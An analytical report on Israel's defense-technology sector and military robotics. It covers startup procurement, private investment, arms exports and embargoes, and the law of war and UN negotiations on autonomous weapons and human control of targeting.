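In early December 2026, Brig. Gen. Benny Aminov, MAFAT's research and development chief, said MAFAT had placed more than NIS 1 billion in orders with startups and defense-tech companies during the year, according to Israel National News' *Israeli defense startups top $5B in IPOs and acquisitions* (2026). But the ministry had already reported about NIS 1 billion for the first half. Either orders fell sharply after June or, more likely, Aminov was giving a rough minimum.

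The ministry did not publish its total orders with these figures, so the startups' share of orders is unknown. Elmas reported that Daniel Gold, the head of MAFAT, decided to give at least 10 percent of the 2026 research budget to startups instead of the three large companies. In *Defense-Tech Companies Working With the DDR&D Raised Over $1 Billion* (2025), the Israel Ministry of Defense promised a "double-digit percentage" to a wider group that also included small and medium-sized firms. Aminov said MAFAT was trying to double the research budget.

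Orders to startups doubled, although Kohn had expected fewer in 2026 because he thought there would be less fighting. The wars in Iran and Lebanon probably help explain the increase. The ministry credits growing demand and its own support for startups.

Gold described a tender for attack drones in which a consortium of startups beat all three large companies. A consortium can combine one company's airframe with another's navigation software, but the army then needs to know who is responsible when the drone fails.

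Israel used unmanned ground vehicles from the startup Ottopia in Gaza, Lebanon and Syria, according to Estrin's NPR report *After two years of war, Israeli weapons makers showcase their new tech* (2025). Ottopia's founder, Amit Rosenzweig, said a soldier could control a tank or armored carrier with a joystick. In August 2026 Ottopia took part in a meeting between Baram and about 20 company heads, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Defense Ministry officials discuss strategy for munitions independence*. Neither article reports the value of Ottopia's orders or whether the company worked with the AI and Autonomy Administration.

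Estrin also described eyesAtop, which makes handheld screens that soldiers use to coordinate several kinds of drones. Its founder said a pilot could fly any new drone on the first day. If that is right, the military could add competing drone suppliers without making soldiers learn the separate controls that each might otherwise bring.

#### Three counts of private money

Published investment figures for 2025 and 2026 look contradictory because they measure different things.

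| Source | What it counts | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAFAT | Funding and sales of companies that work with it | Over $1 billion | No matching total |
| Aminov | Stock market listings and acquisitions of such companies | No matching total | Over $5 billion |
| Mandel | Investment in Israeli defense technology | $360 million | About $1 billion, forecast |

Acquisitions explain part of the difference. Elmas reported that about $400 million of MAFAT's 2025 total came from one American company, Ondas, which bought several Israeli firms. Ondas paid $225 million for Sentrycs, which makes anti-drone systems. The money from an acquisition normally goes to a company's previous owners, so not all of Aminov's $5 billion is for new weapons.

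To support private investment, the Defense and Finance ministries also planned two state-guaranteed funds worth NIS 200 million in total. In September 2026 they chose Adir Capital and Sling Capital to run them. Adir's chairman, Michel Yanko, led the IDF's Technology and Logistics Directorate during the war, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli defense, finance ministries announce defense-tech capital fund tenders*. He should know which products the army needs, but the companies his fund invests in may sell to his former colleagues.

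### Baram's plan for more competition

Amir Baram, the ministry's director general, said at Tel Aviv University on 2 December 2026 that the ministry wanted more defense companies, was opening the market to competition and was shortening procurement. He called "bureaucracy that slows down the battlefield" a security risk, according to Israel National News' *Defense chief* (2026). He also promised investment underground, at sea and under water, with an emphasis on autonomous and unmanned systems.

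The reports of his speech give neither a target for how long a purchase should take nor details of which checks the ministry would remove. The policy is hard to judge without those details, because the checks could range from duplicate signatures to safety trials whose removal could lead to deaths.

When the army does not yet know which design works best, competition lets several companies try different ideas and helps the ministry negotiate a lower price. Baram told startups in August that the ministry was not choosing between them and the large manufacturers. He wanted them to compete, but also to form partnerships that build startups' technology into the large companies' systems.

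Israel still has only one main buyer, the ministry, as Elmas noted. A startup that loses an order there has no other Israeli military to sell to. The new branch would not change that unless it had its own budget.

Industry executives also want more predictable demand. Several complained at a conference on the day of Baram's speech that the defense establishment did not always think long term and that everything was "here and now", Globes reported. Faster contracts would not solve that problem, because a company that builds a production line needs to know whether orders will continue after the war. Baram had acknowledged this in August, when he said the ministry would encourage long-term contracts, among other things.

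### "Combat-proven" as a sales claim

Mandel said most Israeli defense technologies were "combat-proven" and had saved hundreds of soldiers. The Post's article did not explain how he reached that number. A drone can be used often in combat and still fail often. Buyers need to know how many missions it flew and what went wrong, but companies have little reason to publish that information.

Kohn said that MAFAT helps sellers by confirming to investors, on request, that a company has received its orders, as it had recently done for a German fund. The confirmation shows that the army bought the product, but not how well it worked. Lital Leshem, a defense investor, called work with MAFAT and the IDF a significant endorsement, but said companies still had to meet foreign customers' requirements.

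Some companies use footage of attacks in their marketing. At the ministry-sponsored conference in December 2025, the head of the drone maker UVision showed footage of two drones striking a building in Gaza, Peled reported in the Wall Street Journal article *Israel's Latest Military Tech*. After an angry reaction online earlier that year, Rafael had withdrawn a video of its Firefly weapon killing a person in Gaza. About 30 students and academics protested outside the December conference, Estrin reported. One of them, the anthropologist Ofra Goldstein-Gidoni, said that drones had killed many people and that Israelis were complicit.

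The concern is that companies profit when the army uses their weapons and videos of the strikes impress buyers. Neither reporter described a case in which the IDF chose a target or a weapon to help a sale. There is better evidence that the videos are selective, since the public sees successful strikes approved for release and very few failures.

### Exports and embargoes

Israeli companies signed a record $19.2 billion in defense export contracts in 2025, nearly 30 percent more than the year before. In the Israel Ministry of Defense's *All-Time Defense Export Record* (2026), Baram said the budget for building up the IDF "relies heavily" on these international partnerships. The ministry's *Israel MOD Director General Conducts Working Visit to IWI* quotes him describing "a virtuous cycle" in which export income helps Israel produce more systems for its own army.

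Drones made up 4 percent of the total, or about $770 million. That is less than the value of one deal announced in autumn 2025, under which UVision and an American partner were to supply the US Army with explosive drones for $982 million. The ministry may count such weapons as missiles, or may have counted only part of the deal, so the 4 percent figure probably understates how much companies earn from unmanned weapons.

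Exports can save the IDF money by spreading development costs over more buyers. But export orders can also compete with the IDF's own orders for factory time, and a weapon that Israel sells abroad is easier for an enemy to study. Baram said in December that the ministry's dilemma was which new capabilities to share and when. Defense Minister Israel Katz has said the industry must above all keep meeting the IDF's wartime needs.

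Several governments restricted this trade because of the war in Gaza. In summer 2025, Germany stopped shipments of equipment that Israel could use there, then resumed them after the October ceasefire. Britain kept an Israeli ministry delegation out of an arms fair, Peled reported. In June 2026, France barred Israel from having a national pavilion at Eurosatory, a large exhibition in Paris, according to *Israeli arms sales break record for 5th year in row* (Fabian, 2026).

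Ministry officials replied that European demand remained high, and the figures mostly support them. Europe bought $6.9 billion of Israeli arms in 2025, $1 billion less than in 2024, but Fabian attributed the 2024 peak to a $4.6 billion sale of Arrow 3 missile defenses to Germany. The officials were more worried about the war in Ukraine, which has given foreign competitors combat experience too, and about the strong shekel, which cuts exporters' profits.

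Startups may be more exposed to boycotts and sanctions than these totals suggest, because a startup may run out of money after losing one foreign contract, while a large manufacturer can operate for years on its existing orders. Leshem said 99 percent of her fund's investors were American and that some feared boycotts and sanctions would keep Israeli companies out of the United States and Europe.

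### Imported parts

An embargo on parts would affect the branch more directly than lost exports would. One missing motor or chip can stop production of a drone that is otherwise made in Israel. Baram told the startups in August that Israel could not let its operations depend on "a supply chain we do not control". He acknowledged that becoming independent in critical components would take time and called startups part of the solution. The ministry's account of the meeting does not list the parts Israel imports for its robots.

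One way to reduce this dependence is to pair a large order with a new factory in Israel, as the ministry did in Elbit's ammunition contract. Doing the same for every drone part would be expensive, because a factory that mainly supplies one small army may have to charge more than a foreign mass producer. Storing spare parts is cheaper and works for a short embargo, but small drone designs change quickly and old parts may not fit.

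Foreign ownership is a related risk. The acquisitions that Aminov presented as a success can put Israeli suppliers under foreign control, even if their engineers and production stay in Israel.

### What a short trial can miss

The ministry argues that delay is dangerous, and for soldiers facing a new weapon it often is. But a short trial can miss faults that matter once thousands of soldiers depend on a product. Suppose a drone fails on one flight in 20. The chance that it completes a trial without a failure is:

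chance of a perfect trial = 0.95 ^ number of flights

A drone that fails on 5 percent of its flights would have about a 21 percent chance of passing a 30-flight trial that allows no failures. If the army then bought 1,000 of them, it could expect about 50 failures the first time it flew them all. A 60-flight trial would cut the chance of passing to about 5 percent and, at ten flights a day, would take only three more days.

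Testers need about 3,000 flights to have a 95 percent chance of seeing a fault that occurs once in 1,000 flights. That is too many for a quick purchase, and a trial in open country would still miss faults that appear only under jamming or in dust.

The ministry could instead buy a small batch, record every failure in service and place a larger order only if the failure rate is acceptable. Soldiers' comments and quarterly reviews at the AI and Autonomy Administration could support this approach. The first users would still face more risk, and the approach works only if they report failures even when a commander or a company wants the product to succeed.

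## Human control and the law of war

Zamir did not say who would decide to fire during the "independent missions" he foresees for unmanned systems. Calcalist quoted his sentence and JNS paraphrased it, but neither reported anything about human approval. The law of war limits who or what may make that decision, though Israel and many other countries disagree about how much.

### What "independent missions" could mean

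The phrase fits at least four arrangements.

| Arrangement | The soldier's part | The machine's part | Public evidence in Israel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote steering | Drives or flies it, and fires | Follows commands | Common in Gaza and Lebanon |
| Self-navigation | Approves each strike | Finds its way | Some, mainly for bulldozers |
| Finishing an approved attack | Chooses a particular target | Follows and hits it | Little |
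| Selecting targets | Sets the area, time and type of target | Picks a target and attacks | Mainly against missiles and radars |

Recent experience best supports remote steering, perhaps with some self-navigation. But weapons that select their own targets already exist. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, defines autonomous weapons broadly. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) classifies a weapon as autonomous if it selects and attacks targets without further human intervention after a person activates it. That includes systems that shoot down incoming rockets and certain drones that circle until they detect a target.

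For years Israel has had the Trophy system, which fires at rockets approaching a tank faster than the crew could react, and the Harpy, a drone from Israel Aerospace Industries that searches for enemy radars and dives into them. These weapons target rockets and radars, so they aren't evidence that Israel lets machines choose people to attack. In the documented cases from Gaza and Lebanon, people chose the targets. In his sentence, Zamir neither announced a change to that practice nor ruled one out.

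### Which duties bind Israel

The law of war, or international humanitarian law, has no special rules for autonomous weapons, but its general rules apply to the people who use such weapons.

Distinction means that soldiers may attack only fighters and military objectives, though civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in the fighting. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Precaution requires commanders to do everything feasible to check the target and reduce civilian harm. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances. Commanders must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes clear that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive.

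Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that Israel has not joined, sets out these duties most fully. Many of its rules are also customary law, which consists of rules that states follow because they consider them legally binding. Customary law also binds states that have not joined the treaty.

| Duty | Main treaty text | How it binds Israel |
|---|---|---|
| Sparing the wounded and those who surrender | Geneva Conventions of 1949, common Article 3 | Treaty and custom |
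| Distinction | Additional Protocol I, Articles 48, 51 and 52 | Custom |
| Proportionality | Additional Protocol I, Articles 51 and 57 | Custom |
| Precaution | Additional Protocol I, Article 57 | Custom |
| Legal review of new weapons | Additional Protocol I, Article 36 | Not by treaty, and custom is disputed |

Israel's Supreme Court applied distinction and proportionality as customary law in its 2006 judgment on targeted killings. It also required well-verified information before such a strike and an independent investigation afterward. This leaves little doubt that the main duties bind Israel, although lawyers can still disagree about their details.

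The weakest obligation is the legal review, in which a state checks whether it could lawfully use a new weapon in the expected circumstances. The ICRC wants every state to conduct these reviews. It also says a state must repeat the review when a change, including one produced by machine learning, affects how a weapon selects or attacks targets. A new program for recognizing launchers would therefore need a new review, though a better map display would not. Repeated reviews could be demanding for the branch because drone software changes often.

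### A drone that loses its radio link

Suppose an officer watches a drone's video of a rocket launcher in a field, sees nobody near it and approves the attack. The drone is 2 kilometers away and flying at 100 km/h when jamming cuts the link. It will arrive 72 seconds later. The officer's knowledge of the scene goes out of date during that time, at a rate that is easy to estimate:

distance a person can walk = walking speed × (distance left ÷ drone's speed)

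A person walking at 1.4 meters a second covers about 100 meters in 72 seconds, so anyone within that distance of the launcher when the video stopped could be standing beside it when the drone hits. If the drone is only 200 meters from the launcher when the link fails, it arrives in about seven seconds, and the same person has walked about 10 meters.

The drone's designers have to decide in advance what it does next.

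| Setting | Who chose the target | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Break off | Nobody is attacked | The drone may come down somewhere else with its explosives |
| Finish the attack | The officer | Civilians may have arrived |
| Look for another launcher | Software | No person has assessed the new target or its surroundings |

Distinction is fairly easy to satisfy if the drone finishes the attack on the same launcher, because a launcher is a military objective by nature and remains one wherever it stands. A civilian truck carrying rockets is a military objective only because of its use. If the crew unloads the rockets and drives away, the truck may regain its protection before the drone arrives. The drone could also lose sight of the truck and lock on to a similar one that the officer never saw.

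Proportionality depends on what the officer could reasonably expect when approving the strike. An officer who knows that the enemy often jams drones should expect a lost link and consider who might enter the area before the strike. There may be nobody to enter an empty field in 72 seconds, but that is much too long beside a school at closing time.

The duty of precaution is harder to meet once the link fails, because the officer can't see a child approaching or cancel the attack. The law requires only feasible precautions, and soldiers can't recall an artillery shell in flight either. But the duty also covers the choice of weapon. In the ICRC's view, the law may require a weapon that lets a person intervene if using it is feasible and the ability to intervene would reduce civilian harm. A drone that breaks off its attack when it loses contact could be the better choice in a town.

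With the same drone and approval, finishing the attack could therefore be lawful in the open field but unlawful beside the school. The officer's approval does not cover looking for another launcher. For that, someone would have had to assess every possible strike in the search area before launch.

The ICRC does not count a drone as autonomous merely because it locks on to a target a person has already defined. Israel takes a similar view and defended it at the UN a week before Zamir announced the branch.

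### Israel's position on human judgment

The main talks on autonomous weapons take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the convention's group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems, described an autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention.

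On 1 September 2026 the group discussed an exception for weapons whose users have already determined the specific target. Some countries wanted the user to determine the moment of the attack too. Israel's delegate objected that once personnel have chosen the target, the critical human judgment "has already been made", according to the United Nations' automatic transcript, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026).

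That argument is convincing for a strike a few seconds later, but less so for a drone that waits behind a hill for an hour. Norway's delegate wanted the exception to depend on the circumstances of the attack as well as the target. Singapore's delegate replied that nobody can determine those circumstances in advance, since the weather or the enemy may change them, and suggested that users take the anticipated circumstances into account. Singapore's wording would suit the launcher case, because the officer would have to consider the 72 seconds but not predict them exactly.

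Israel does not accept that the law requires human control of weapons. In a 2024 submission to the UN Secretary-General, it called existing law "a sufficient legal framework" and wrote that human control is "not an end in and of itself". It treated human control, predictability and reliability as ideas that can help a state apply the law but are not legal rules.

Israel (2016) earlier told the Geneva talks that it was "safe to assume" human judgment would be an integral part of the process. It also said such weapons should be reliable and predictable. These statements are compatible if Israel expects human judgment as good practice but rejects it as a separate legal duty. The distinction matters because a military can change its practice without breaking the law.

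A 2025 submission on military AI gives the most detail on Israel's general policy. In it, Israel listed a "responsible chain of human command and control" among widely shared principles, along with legal reviews and oversight by senior officials. Israel had also endorsed a legally non-binding, American-led political declaration on military AI. A chain of command does not necessarily mean that a person approves each strike, since a commander who sends out a drone for an hour to look for launchers is still part of the chain.

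At a United Nations session in Geneva, Israel's delegate also supported changing "human judgment and control" to "control and human judgment", according to the UN transcript. Israel thought the older phrase suggested that a person must supervise the weapon throughout its operation. It said people could also exercise judgment when they design a system, plan a mission or activate the weapon.

Britain supported the change too. The ICRC's delegate agreed that the law does not always require direct control of the weapon, but said people must control its effects in each attack. Despite the dispute over wording, the two sides therefore disagree less about the general principle than about whether a treaty should set specific limits.

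#### Votes in the General Assembly

In November 2023, Israel was one of eight states that abstained when a UN General Assembly committee voted on the first resolution on lethal autonomous weapons. It voted for a December 2024 resolution on military AI more broadly.

In 2025, 156 states backed another UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots (2025), a campaign for a treaty. In it, the Assembly called for completing the Geneva draft "with a view to future negotiations". Such resolutions put political pressure on states but don't bind them.

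### Whether existing law is enough

The ICRC wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons that target people, and those whose effects users can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The treaty would limit other autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, and restrict where and how long they operate. The ICRC's main argument is that a person's legal status can change in seconds. A soldier putting down a rifle to surrender may look to a sensor much like one about to raise it. Wounded soldiers move in many different ways, and a programmer probably couldn't describe all of them in advance.

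Objects can also change status, as when a bus carries troops in the morning and schoolchildren in the afternoon. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) objected that the draft no longer limited autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature and did not ban those aimed at people. It also warned that police forces and armed groups could acquire such weapons.

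Human rights groups want similar limits. In January, Human Rights Watch (2026) argued that human control means little unless users can predict, trace and explain a weapon's effects. In September, the group urged states to adopt the draft unchanged or strengthen it. Stop Killer Robots (2026) said that more than 70 states were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft.

Israel replies that a weapon's legality depends on how a military uses it, and that new technology can help soldiers obey the law. Russia and the United States also argue that existing law is enough, ThePrint reported in March 2026. Turkey's delegate said in September that the draft's wording created no new legal standard and did not require constant human control, according to a United Nations transcript. Singapore argued against such a requirement because incoming missiles may leave only seconds to respond, too little time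 for a person to intervene meaningfully.

Missile defense is a good argument against requiring a person to approve every shot, but it does little to justify letting machines attack people, who, unlike missiles, can surrender. The ICRC's proposal accounts for this difference because it would restrict defensive systems without banning them.

Israel's argument about context is stronger. An anti-ship weapon may be safe in a closed combat zone and dangerous in a busy strait, so its design alone is not enough to judge it. But a treaty can also regulate context by limiting where and for how long a weapon may be used and what types of target it may attack.

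The ICRC agrees that existing law supports many of its proposed limits. It wants a treaty partly to make the rules clearer, because states interpret the same general duties differently. Israel's interpretation would leave many of the decisions to commanders and military lawyers. The case for outside limits is stronger when outsiders can't see how they make those decisions.

Even the ICRC's proposed treaty on autonomous weapons would not cover some of the most serious harm documented in Gaza. Its definition excludes both Lavender and the remote-controlled carriers packed with explosives, because a person ordered the attack in each case. The ordinary duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution apply to both.

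### The November 2026 review conference

The expert group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to the United Nations (2026). The convention's 128 parties then had to decide at a review conference in Geneva whether to start negotiating a treaty. Midway through the week, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favor of a binding agreement (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

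A majority was not enough, because the convention works by consensus and one state can block a decision. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) details the changes made on the final night. At about 2:00 on 21 November, the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia objected. By 3:30, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

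The parties did not agree on a specific mandate to negotiate a binding ban (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). They are to work on an instrument by 2028 but have not settled whether it will be binding. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, called the result "an empty agreement".

Israel's role is less clear. Mills (2026), in *UN Robot Arms Talks Collapse, No Binding Treaty Until 2028*, named it with Russia and the United States as an opponent of a binding treaty, which fits Israel's published views. Løvold, in a much fuller account, blames Russia and the United States and does not mention Israel, so there is little reason to think Israel's opposition decided the outcome.

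Stop Killer Robots pointed out that a majority of the parties, 65 or more, could call a negotiating conference open to all states. Supporters could also negotiate a treaty outside the convention, as states did in 1997 to ban anti-personnel mines. Israel never joined that ban, and a treaty on autonomous weapons would bind Israel only with its consent. A widely accepted treaty could still affect Israeli companies if their foreign customers had to follow it.

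### Whether quick approval is a real check

A person's approval is useful only if that person can notice a mistake and is free to reject the target. Stop Killer Robots warns about automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's suggestion too readily. In a hypothetical case where software proposes 1,000 targets and 100 are wrong, a reviewer who accepts every suggestion would approve all 100 wrong targets.

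| | Careful review | Quick review |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong targets rejected | 80 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| Correct targets rejected | 45 of 900 | 9 of 900 |
| Targets approved | 875 | 981 |
| Share of approved targets that are wrong | 2.3% | 9.2% |

Without any review, 10 percent of the targets would be wrong. The quick review lowers that only to 9.2 percent, even though a person approves every strike. The careful review lowers it much further but loses 45 correct targets.

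The result an army gets depends on the evidence available to the person deciding, as well as on speed. An operator watching live video of a launcher may need only a few seconds because most of the evidence is on the screen, but an officer looking at a man's name and rating can't learn in 20 seconds whether the man shares a phone with his brother.

The workload does not seem to have made 20-second checks unavoidable, even though experienced analysts were scarce. The IDF attacked about 430 targets a day in the first 35 days of the Gaza war. Checking each one for 20 minutes would have taken about 143 hours of work a day, or about 18 officers on eight-hour shifts. Three separate 20-minute reviews of each target would have taken about 54 officers. The true number would be higher because officers also have to examine the targets they reject.

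The duty of precaution requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target. A quick decision is much easier to defend when a rocket crew is about to fire than when a suspect is at home for the night and the officer has hours to check.

The IDF could test whether its reviewers catch mistakes by adding known false targets to their lists and removing those targets before any strike. Airports test security staff similarly by inserting pictures of weapons into X-ray scans. A high detection rate would be much better evidence of human control than a signature on every strike. The IDF has not published a detection rate for its reviewers.

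### Rules for the branch

Neither Zamir's speech nor the published reports about the branch include a rule on the use of force specific to it. The IDF may have a classified one, since armies rarely publish their instructions for opening fire. The IDF's general targeting rules presumably apply to the branch's soldiers too.

The branch would also need rules for what a machine may do after launch. One rule would have to set how long an approval lasts once the operator can no longer see the target. Under a 30-second limit, the drone in the launcher example would have had to break off, because it was still 72 seconds from the target.
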